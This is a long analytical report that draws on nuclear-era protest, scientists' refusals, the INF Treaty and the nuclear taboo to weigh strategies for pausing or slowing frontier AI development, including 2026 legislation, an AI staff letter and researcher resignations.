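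The Sanders-Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and to using tools such as export controls to stop others from building it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives the aim as preventing superintelligence "anywhere in the world". But the United States would pause first, without waiting for those agreements, and then try to persuade China.

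This invites the objection that Forsberg designed her proposal to avoid. The week Sanders and Casar presented their bill, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, but replied that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own view of acceptable risk.

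Casar's reply works well for harms that a company causes at home, because preventing them would make Americans safer whatever China did. It works less well for superintelligence, which would threaten Americans even if a Chinese laboratory built it. But Trump's boast supports Casar's argument. If American companies really are far ahead, they could stop for a while without losing the lead, and the government could use that time to negotiate.

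A mutual pause would probably attract a wider range of supporters. Sanders himself urged Trump to agree on limits with Xi Jinping, and Representative Ro Khanna called for a deal with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has backed an attempt to slow down if other countries do the same. Demanding a bilateral pause would put pressure on both men to show that they meant it.

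Asking for a mutual halt also has a drawback: a government can respond by opening talks, as Reagan's did, and keep building while they drag on. A domestic AI pause would be much harder to pass, but it would bind American companies from the day it took effect. Campaigners could combine the two by asking for a short American pause that lapses unless China matches it by a fixed date. They could test each version cheaply by putting it on the ballot in a few conservative districts, as Kehler did in 1980, before organizing a mass rally.

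## Scientists who refused weapons work

While the freeze campaigners asked governments to stop building nuclear weapons, some scientists refused to work on them. A refusal can deprive a project of people it cannot easily replace, show outsiders that experts doubt the project, or help set a professional norm against such work. In the nuclear cases, refusals rarely slowed projects by depriving them of labour, and they persuaded outsiders only when the scientists could explain their reasons in public.

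### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared that Hitler would get one first. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat recalled General Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When it became clear late that year that Germany had abandoned its own project, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

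Rotblat was one physicist among thousands, and his departure made no visible difference to the bomb. It also could not influence anyone else, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss it. The chief had a dossier accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he still had to tell people that he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

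When Rotblat asked colleagues why they had stayed, they most often said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. An open resignation might have swayed that last group. But Rotblat thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

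His influence came later. He moved into medical physics, helped found the Pugwash conferences and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and on 30 October all eight members present advised against it. They were giving advice, not refusing to work on the bomb, but they included Enrico Fermi, whose help the project's leaders would badly want.

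The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that a hydrogen bomb would have no natural size limit, because designers could keep adding cheap fuel. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build one, since it "might become a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same promise, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke it. If the Soviets built the weapon anyway, the members argued, America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. The members also recommended more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

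President Truman overruled the advisers in January 1950. They had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement, but their own report stayed secret, so their doubts could not reach voters. They also did not set a norm of refusal. Fermi helped with the calculations after Truman's decision, and so did Hans Bethe, who had at first declined to take part.

This is still the best case from nuclear history for withholding labour, because so few people could do the theoretical work. In August 1950 Los Alamos (1950) reported "severe limits set by insufficient manpower" and could not yet say whether any hydrogen bomb was feasible. A lasting refusal by a handful of leading theorists might have delayed the project by months or more. But the laboratory was also waiting for faster computers and, above all, lacked a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found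 one in 1951.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. It was too optimistic in thinking the Soviets might need more than a decade to build a hydrogen bomb, since they tested a full one in 1955. But its argument about retaliation did not depend on that forecast.

At his security hearing in 1954, a lawyer pressed Oppenheimer on whether he had opposed only a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Time's *National Affairs* printed his answer about the statement he had signed: "It opposed the program." The government withdrew his security clearance, partly because of his advice against the bomb.

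### The Göttingen Eighteen

In 1957 West Germany's government wanted to equip its army with tactical nuclear weapons, for use on the battlefield. Leading physicists had failed to stop the plan in private talks, according to the University of Göttingen's *The "Göttingen Manifesto"*. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then called such weapons little more than a development of artillery.

On 12 April eighteen scientists replied publicly that each of these weapons could do about as much damage as the Hiroshima bomb. The signatories included Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, the chemists who had discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, who had led Germany's wartime uranium research. In the text, reprinted in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, they also pledged not to take part in making, testing or using nuclear weapons. They wanted to continue their work on peaceful nuclear energy.

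Nobody was asking the eighteen physicists to build a bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, and its army would have relied on American warheads, so the plan did not need their labour. They also lost little by refusing. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest of the physicists*, found that all eighteen gained prominence, and that moral responsibility was only one of their motives, alongside the public image of nuclear physics and the politics of science funding.

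The scientists did change the debate. Lorenz concludes that they forced the government to respond and gave later protest movements a precedent to cite. The Spectator (1957) reported that many West Germans saw them as Luthers. But Adenauer won an absolute majority in September 1957, and in 1958 parliament approved nuclear-capable weapons for the army. West Germany never built its own bomb, but it had already promised not to before the scientists spoke out.

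### The boycott of Star Wars

Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative needed far more scientists than any of these projects except the Manhattan Project. Its research office began recruiting at universities in the spring of 1985. The office received about 3,000 enquiries and called the response overwhelming. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois set out to show otherwise.

Scientists opposed to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) circulated a pledge calling it "ill conceived and dangerous" and promising "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The wording, which the American Physical Society has published, makes clear that they mainly wanted to deny the programme legitimacy rather than talent. They thought that researchers who took the money would lend the programme their universities' prestige and help it win votes in Congress.

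The pledge spread quickly. Physics Today reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985. In October The Harvard Crimson (1985) counted more than 40 campuses, including 12 where most of the physics faculty had signed. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* put the total by May 1986 at 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, with majorities in 59 physics departments. That autumn organisers told the Christian Science Monitor that nearly 60 per cent of the faculty at 20 top-ranked physics departments had joined (quoted alongside UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars*, 1985).

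Officials were annoyed but not short of staff. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, pointed out that very little of its research was basic science and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical workers had signed. He had a point, since even at Cornell the head of electrical engineering estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told senators he did not want to fund even basic research at places where a researcher was "outspoken in his rejection of department aims".

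Spending on SDI rose from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, so the boycott did not stop its growth. But Congress gave Reagan less than he requested each year, and far less than the five-year, $26 billion programme described in the Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on 'Star Wars'* (1985). Expert doubt probably contributed to the lower funding, but Congress was also trying to reduce a large budget deficit.

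The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid a polling firm to interview 549 randomly chosen physicists. The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 per cent to 29, and those who said they knew most about it were the most opposed. Yet they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 per cent to 21, so the boycott went further than most of the profession wanted, at least for that kind of research. The public was harder to persuade, with 62 per cent of Americans saying in January 1985 that such a system could work and 58 per cent still saying so in November.

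A panel appointed by the American Physical Society, with access to secret data, made a more detailed criticism in April 1987. It concluded that scientists would need at least another decade of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. I suspect this did more damage to SDI than the pledge, because officials could dismiss the pledge as political but had to answer the panel's technical findings.

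The boycott came close to setting a norm in universities. Members of the American Mathematical Society voted by 57 per cent to lend SDI no support, as Shulman reported in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. But opponents at Cornell dropped the idea of banning SDI research from the campus. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina urged "extreme caution" about pressuring colleagues, though he was deeply worried about the programme's goals.

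The norm barely reached the weapons laboratories. Peter Hagelstein, who had designed the X-ray laser that inspired SDI, resigned from Livermore, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*, but the laboratory carried on without him. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories wrote a separate letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research. They did not pledge to refuse the work, because some of them would have had to resign to keep that pledge.

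### The replacement argument

Hagelstein's laboratory illustrates the usual objection to refusing weapons work, which is that someone else will do it. How much that matters depends on how many people refuse and how good their replacements are.

Suppose 100 equally productive researchers would finish a project in 24 months. If 20 refuse and the employer replaces them with people who are 80 per cent as productive, the team works at 96 per cent of its original speed (80 + 20 × 0.8) and finishes in 25 months, so the refusal delays the project by one month. The table shows the delay in months for other cases.

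| Share who refuse | Substitutes 80% as productive | Substitutes 50% as productive | No substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 |

Scientists who refuse weapons work achieve a lot only if there are many of them and good substitutes are scarce. A norm against the work matters because it can discourage the substitutes too.

The example assumes that progress depends only on the amount of labour. If a project needs one key idea, as the hydrogen bomb did, losing the person who would have had it could slow the work far more than the table shows. If an AI company is short of chips rather than people, losing staff would slow it less.

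### The 2026 letter and Coxon's resignation

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace" AI research as it becomes automated. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, stressed that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down.

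Like the laboratory scientists of 1986, the signatories asked the government to act but stayed in their jobs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so signing was hardly rebellious. Even so, Deseret News (2026) reports that at least a quarter of the 1,376 people who had signed by August did so anonymously. Some of them presumably feared trouble at work.

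On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Revkin (2026) reprinted his statement in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that AI developers sincerely think their technology could "kill us all" by the end of the decade.

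His refusal is more convincing than the Göttingen scientists' because it cost him financially. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He was warning about where the race would lead, so outsiders learned what an informed person feared but did not learn of any new misconduct.

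Losing one pretraining researcher will not slow Anthropic much, but the resignation worked well as a signal. The post had more than 115 million views within days, according to Axios.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that two colleagues who stayed also backed Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Rotblat's colleagues never had the chance to support him publicly.

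### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded staff to follow Coxon. Bengio accepts that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build safer AI, and told readers that it needs "people like you".

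The obvious reply is that the people who leave are the ones most likely to object. Suppose 20 of the 100 researchers in the earlier example would speak up against a dangerous release. If 15 of them leave and the company hires replacements who would not speak up and are 80 per cent as productive, the project is delayed by about three weeks and only 5 of the 20 objectors remain.

Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left for METR, an independent evaluator, where he hopes to show that outside checks are possible. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* answers "it's complicated" and advises anyone who takes such a job to be willing to leave.

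The Manhattan Project offers some evidence both for staying and for leaving. The Chicago scientists could write the Franck Report because they had stayed, but officials rejected their advice. Rotblat left and later helped build Pugwash, which may have contributed to the ABM Treaty. These examples involve too few people to settle whether leaving is generally better, and Rotblat's resignation may not have caused his later success.

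The nuclear cases are a better guide to how to refuse than to whether to refuse. Scientists who quit quietly achieved almost nothing, while those who acted together and gave technical reasons in public at least made officials answer them. So a researcher who has decided to leave an AI project should say why, if possible, but should not expect the project to slow down much.

The physicists who boycotted SDI withheld work on the weapon itself, as Coxon withheld work on more capable models. These cases don't show whether a safety researcher should leave. When one does, the company loses someone whose job is to find and reduce the danger, and it may build the next model just as fast. Whether that loss matters depends on whether managers listen to safety staff, which varies between companies and is hard to judge from outside. I find Bengio's argument much stronger for people who make models more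 capable than for the safety staff he most wants to recruit.

Capabilities researchers may also have more power to slow AI development now than they will later. Companies are trying to automate AI research, and the more of it their models can do, the less they will need researchers who might refuse to do it.

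## European missile protests and the 1987 INF Treaty

While American scientists were boycotting SDI, campaigners in Western Europe were trying to keep new American missiles out of their countries. They failed, and the missiles began arriving in late 1983. Four years later, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy those missiles, along with the Soviet ones they were meant to counter.

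### The missiles and NATO's 1979 decision

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit targets across Western Europe with little warning but could not reach most of the United States. NATO had no equivalent land-based missile. If SS-20s struck Europe, an American president might have to reply with long-range weapons, which would invite Soviet retaliation against American cities. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, feared that Soviet leaders might conclude no president would take that risk, a problem strategists called decoupling.

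NATO responded in December 1979 with the dual-track decision, under which it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles unless talks with Moscow on limiting such weapons succeeded. The Pershing II worried Moscow most because it could reach Soviet territory so quickly. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker (2021) report in *The INF Treaty of 1987* that the Soviet Union and Western peace groups put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts put it at 15 to 20.

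The allies wanted the missiles for different reasons, as Barton's *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?* explains using British archives. Schmidt wanted to correct an imbalance, so he would not need the missiles if the Soviet Union removed its SS-20s. Michael Quinlan, a senior British defence official, thought NATO needed an option between battlefield nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war, whatever weapons the Soviet Union had. An offer to cancel the whole deployment therefore made sense by Schmidt's reasoning but not by Quinlan's.

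### How protest led to the zero option

By 1981 hundreds of thousands of Europeans were protesting against the missiles, according to *Dr Strangelove Lives On* (Evangelista, 2026). The pressure was most dangerous for Schmidt, whose own party was turning against the deployment. In May he threatened to resign if the party withdrew its support. By August his government had decided that NATO would have to publicly mention the goal of zero missiles. It preferred "zero plus", in which NATO would aim for zero but accept equal numbers of missiles at a higher level. The other allies came to accept this position.

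Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense who distrusted arms control, wanted to offer only the zero option. He thought the new missiles had little military value, but he expected Moscow to refuse, which would leave European governments no excuse for not deploying them. His boss, Caspar Weinberger, made the case to President Reagan on 13 October 1981. If the Soviets refused, Weinberger said, "they would take the blame", and if they agreed, the United States would regain the balance it had lost.

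Reagan chose the strict version and announced it on 18 November. The United States would cancel its planned missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types. Moscow would give up about 1,100 missiles in return for a promise not to deploy American missiles that did not yet exist.

Officials later disagreed about whether they had wanted the Soviets to reject the proposal. An American official recalled in ADST's *Paul Nitze and A Walk in the Woods* (2016) that people thought it was an attempt to sabotage the talks. Thomas Graham, of the government's arms control agency, told Wittner much the same. Perle remembered that Weinberger had been reluctant because he "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". Reagan seems to have liked the proposal because he wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

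They disagreed much less about the influence of protest. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, found that Reagan, Perle, Weinberger and several colleagues all connected the zero option to anti-nuclear feeling. On the night of the announcement, the diplomat Richard Burt told a British campaigner, "we got the idea from your banners". Burt chuckled as he said it, so the remark alone proves little. But Barton's archival evidence shows how the idea could have passed from protesters to Schmidt's party, then to his government and then to Washington.

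### Losing in 1983

The protests grew after Reagan's speech. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024) reports that millions of people marched in the early 1980s and calls the demonstrations the largest for peace in modern European history. According to the Wilson Center, some campaigners wanted a nuclear-free zone "from Poland to Portugal".

Edwin Meese, an adviser to Reagan, called the movement "Soviet-inspired and Soviet-funded" in a recollection quoted by the History News Network. *Do all paths lead to Moscow?* (Nehring and Ziemann, 2012) rejects the idea that West German activists merely served Communist interests, and describes a divided movement with its own debates about peace and democracy. Protesters in London and Bonn carried placards against the Soviet SS-20 as well as the American missiles.

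Allied governments meanwhile pressed Washington to show that it was negotiating seriously. In 1982, during a walk in the woods with his Soviet counterpart, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested giving up the Pershing II in return for fewer SS-20s. The proposal failed. In March 1983 Reagan set aside the zero option and proposed equal numbers of missiles, but that failed too.

The demonstrations resumed on a huge scale that autumn, but the deployment went ahead and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Protest did win a delay in the Netherlands, where the government doubted that parliament would approve the missiles and put off its decision until 1985.

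### Gorbachev accepts zero

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and wanted to end an arms race that he thought was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons in stages, starting with cuts that included the intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff. Like Perle, its drafters apparently expected the other side to refuse. But Gorbachev took the plan seriously, and according to his spokesman he used it to trap his generals into supporting deep cuts.

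When Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik that October, he in effect accepted the zero option and dropped the Soviet demand to count British and French weapons. But he tied the missile deal to limits on SDI, which Reagan refused.

Andrei Sakharov, the weapons designer who had warned about fallout in 1958, argued publicly for separating arms cuts from SDI. The Soviet government had exiled him to the city of Gorky for his dissent, and Gorbachev let him return to Moscow in late 1986. On 11 February 1987 two American arms control advocates, Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel, visited his flat. In a conversation that the KGB recorded, Stone suggested that Sakharov urge Gorbachev to ignore SDI and accept the cuts, and Sakharov said he had been thinking the same.

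Days later Sakharov told an international scientists' forum in Moscow that SDI would never be militarily significant and that the Soviet Union should therefore stop letting it block an agreement. Some Soviet strategists there criticised him heavily. Von Hippel then presented Sakharov's recommendation to Gorbachev at the Kremlin. On 26 February the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, agreed to negotiate on the missiles separately.

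In a book published that year, Gorbachev said the forum had made a great impression on him and linked it to the decision. Von Hippel (2017), in *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*, quotes this passage but acknowledges that others also made Sakharov's argument. The day before the Politburo met, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had sent him a long memo favouring separation, based mostly on American politics. Yakovlev argued that scandal had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office, so Moscow needed a bold step to get any agreement at all.

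The memo is better evidence of Gorbachev's reasons than a book written for the public, and the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that his argument to the Politburo closely followed the memo. In it, Yakovlev analysed a recent visit by Henry Kissinger and other prominent Americans, who had told Soviet officials that the package was blocking progress. Sakharov probably strengthened the case for a decision that others were already urging Gorbachev to make.

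Other scientists may have had more influence, over a longer period. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who had been meeting American arms control advocates since 1983, led a group that convinced Gorbachev that the Soviet Union could defeat SDI at about a tenth of its cost. Gorbachev could then accept a missile deal without first stopping SDI. Savranskaya and Blanton agree that Soviet scientists helped reduce his fear of SDI, but think the trust he developed at his first two meetings with Reagan may have mattered more.

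### What the treaty eliminated

Gorbachev then made further concessions. The most controversial was to include the Oka, a new Soviet missile, even though its tested range of 400 km was below the treaty's lower limit. He and his foreign minister kept the chief of the General Staff out of the meeting where they agreed to it. The defence minister called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May 1987, after a West German teenager embarrassed the armed forces by landing a light aircraft in central Moscow.

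Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, wherever they were based. By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

| | Longer range (over 1,000 km) | Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889, including 654 SS-20s | 957, including 239 Okas | 1,846 |
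| United States | 677 (234 Pershing IIs and 443 cruise missiles) | 169 | 846 |

The missiles eliminated under the INF Treaty carried only 3 or 4 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and each side could keep and reuse the warheads from the missiles it destroyed.

The inspections were far more intrusive than anything the superpowers had accepted before. Inspectors visited bases to check the declared numbers, watched the other side destroy its missiles and kept a permanent watch at the gates of a missile plant in each country. Khrushchev had rejected even a handful of inspections a year in 1963, but by 1987 the Soviet side was willing to accept more intrusive inspections than the Americans were. The inspections continued until 2001.

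In 2014 the United States began publicly accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the INF Treaty, and it ended on 2 August 2019. The treaty had never bound China, which gave both the United States and Russia another reason to want it to end.

### Firmness or protest?

One explanation is that NATO won by refusing to give way. After the deployment began, "the Soviets folded", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan’s Zero Option*. Helmut Kohl, who replaced Schmidt in 1982, went ahead with the missiles and later counted this among his greatest successes, as *The Kohl–Genscher Government and the INF Treaty* recounts.

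The strongest evidence for this view is how much Moscow feared the Pershing II. Just before Reykjavik, Gorbachev described it in a private meeting as "a gun pressed to our temple". The Soviet military supported the treaty largely because it would remove such weapons, despite objecting to losing the Oka missile.

But the Soviets did not give in in 1983. Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, wrote that Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what he intended. Fear of the Pershing II also does not explain why Gorbachev gave up more than two missiles for every one the Americans gave up.

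The rival explanation is that protest led NATO to propose eliminating the missiles and gave Gorbachev reason to trust the West. The first claim is well supported. Without the protests, NATO would probably have proposed that each side keep the same number of missiles, as its 1979 plan envisaged, and some would have stayed.

The evidence that protest built trust is weaker. Gorbachev told the Politburo that separating the missile deal from SDI would be a "response to the state of public opinion around the world". Evangelista writes that European and American activists' ideas about non-threatening defence gained support in Moscow. But Gorbachev could want to impress Western voters without trusting their governments, and his trust in Reagan seems to have come mainly from their meetings.

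Protest therefore best explains why the agreement set the limit at zero, and the deployment helps explain why Moscow wanted an agreement. Neither would have been enough without a Soviet leader willing to accept such unequal terms. If the protesters had stopped the deployment in 1983, Gorbachev might still have cut the SS-20s, but he would have found it much harder to persuade his generals because the Americans would have had no new missiles in Europe to remove in return.

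Many activists did not see the treaty as a victory. Cortright attended a conference of the German Greens in 1987 and found them glum because they had failed to stop the missiles from arriving. He told them to claim the treaty as their own achievement.

### Holding a government to its offer

By 1987 several Western leaders regretted offering the zero option but could not withdraw it. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted she had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept". In February her foreign secretary told his West German counterpart that he had reservations but that they could not reject it while the 1979 decision stood. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, thought going back on the offer would be "political dynamite". Gassert's *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace* describes how Kohl resisted giving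 up West Germany's own ageing Pershing IA missiles but agreed on 26 August to dismantle them.

So campaigners can sometimes hold a government to a demand it adopted for show. But this case was unusually favorable, because Reagan personally liked the idea and the Soviet Union eventually had a leader who wanted to accept it. Perle's version was also clear, since he had left out the flexibility that the allies wanted. Even so, reaching an agreement took six years, during which Reagan temporarily set the zero option aside.

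Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has offered to support an AI pause if everyone else has paused. This resembles Reagan's zero option, since it requires nothing of him until someone accepts. But Reagan needed agreement only from Moscow, whereas a single company that kept going could free Hassabis from his offer. His statement doesn't specify what would count as a pause or how he would know that others had stopped. Few voters have heard of the offer, while millions of Europeans followed the argument over the missiles. As it stands, it would probably not bind Google.

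Campaigners could try to make the statement more binding by asking Google to adopt it as company policy and specify which companies would have to stop, what work they would stop and what proof it would accept. They could also ask Anthropic, whose chief executive has made a similar conditional statement, to sign the same text. If the Chinese government or a rival laboratory then offered to pause on those terms, both companies would have to accept or explain publicly why not. The best time to ask is while a pause still looks unlikely, because companies that expect others to refuse have less reason to insist on loopholes.

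## The nuclear taboo and stigma as a strategy

The INF Treaty eliminated one class of missile and left the superpowers with tens of thousands of other warheads. Yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. The usual explanation is deterrence, but some scholars think leaders also came to believe that a decent government does not use the bomb. If campaigners helped create that belief, it may be their most important achievement, and no government can end it by giving six months' notice, as the INF Treaty allowed.

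### Wars against countries without the bomb

In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, whatever its military value. Non-use alone does not prove that anyone holds this belief, since a government may refrain for other reasons.

The best test of the deterrence explanation is a war against an enemy that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States fought North Korea and China in the early 1950s, North Vietnam in the 1960s and 1970s, and Iraq in 1991 without using nuclear weapons, though none of these enemies had any at the time. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, therefore called the deterrence explanation "either wrong or incomplete". Deterrence still played some part, because the Soviet Union might have come to an ally's aid. But during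 the Korean War, the Soviet arsenal was small and could barely reach the United States.

Some of the strongest evidence of the taboo comes from an official who resented it. In October 1953 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that "we must manage to remove the taboo". That month the government adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as conventional, and Dulles spent about five years arguing in public that the distinction was false. In May 1957 he admitted that world opinion was not ready. If the United States used even small nuclear weapons in a local war, he said, others would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier".

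The dates support only part of Tannenwald's claim that the worldwide movement against nuclear weapons deserves much of the credit for the taboo. Dulles complained about the taboo five months before the Castle Bravo test and four years before SANE was founded, so the mass movement can't have created it. But the movement probably helped defeat his attempt to remove it.

### A tradition, or just a poor weapon?

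The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the weaker term "tradition" to "taboo". In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that leaders held back largely to protect their country's reputation and avoid setting a precedent. People do not usually plan and threaten to break a taboo, but nuclear-armed governments have planned and threatened nuclear strikes for decades. A tradition can also end if leaders decide that it no longer serves them.

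Paul's account fits Eisenhower and Dulles better than Tannenwald's does. Tannenwald acknowledges that they did not share the taboo and were adapting to public opinion. But they had a reputation to protect only because many other people thought using the bomb was wrong. The difference between the two accounts matters to campaigners mainly because a leader who holds back for fear of condemnation may stop doing so if he expects to escape it.

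Another explanation is that nuclear weapons were not much use. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare and few targets that suited them. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, a 1967 study for the Pentagon, Freeman Dyson and three other physicists concluded that the weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, and that American forces would be badly exposed if the other side obtained some and retaliated with them. This explains much of what happened in Vietnam, but not why Dulles, who thought small nuclear weapons were useful, felt unable to use them.

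### What people choose in surveys

If most citizens held a nuclear taboo, they would reject a nuclear strike even when it worked better than the alternatives. *Atomic Aversion* (2013), by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested this by asking Americans whether to use a nuclear or conventional strike to destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory that was building a nuclear bomb. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed.

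Sagan and Valentino then designed a scenario that resembled Truman's choice in 1945. In it, Iran has started a war that has killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can continue a ground invasion that will kill 20,000 more, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When a conventional strike would kill the same number, 67 per cent preferred it. In another version, the nuclear strike would kill two million people, and 60 per cent said they would approve, according to Stanford News (2017).

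*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) surveyed 2,957 Americans in 2024 using a similar scenario and varied the number of soldiers the strike would save.

| Survey | American deaths avoided | Iranian civilians killed | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20,000 | 100,000, by conventional bombs | 67% |
| 2015 | 20,000 | 100,000, by a nuclear bomb | 56% |
| 2024 | Not mentioned | 100,000, by a nuclear bomb | 14% |
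| 2024 | Not mentioned | 2 million, by a nuclear bomb | 15% |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 100,000, by a nuclear bomb | 50% |
| 2024 | 40,000 | 2 million, by a nuclear bomb | 36% |

Support was lower in 2024 than in 2015, but this does not show that the taboo has grown stronger, because the 2024 survey recruited equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from an online panel rather than a representative sample. In both surveys, respondents had to choose between invasion and bombing and could not choose to negotiate. In 2024, they also read that the strike would hasten the war's end. Real leaders would have more options and would be less certain of a strike's effects.

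Even so, the results weaken the case that the public would stop a president from using nuclear weapons. In 2015, calling a strike nuclear reduced support for it by only 11 points. In 2024, more than a fifth of respondents would have used nuclear weapons to save just 100 soldiers.

The 2024 survey also found that people became more willing to support a nuclear strike when they could compare it with a deadlier one. Respondents who had first considered only the strike that would kill two million people were later also offered one that would kill 100,000. Total support for a nuclear strike rose from 28 to 40 per cent, and one respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

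### A norm for leaders

Public support for nuclear use matters less if leaders are more reluctant than the public, and they seem to be. *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) reports parallel experiments in which military officers and strategists were significantly less willing to use nuclear weapons than the American public. Members of the public who knew or cared more about the subject held views similar to theirs. *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf) also found a substantial gap.

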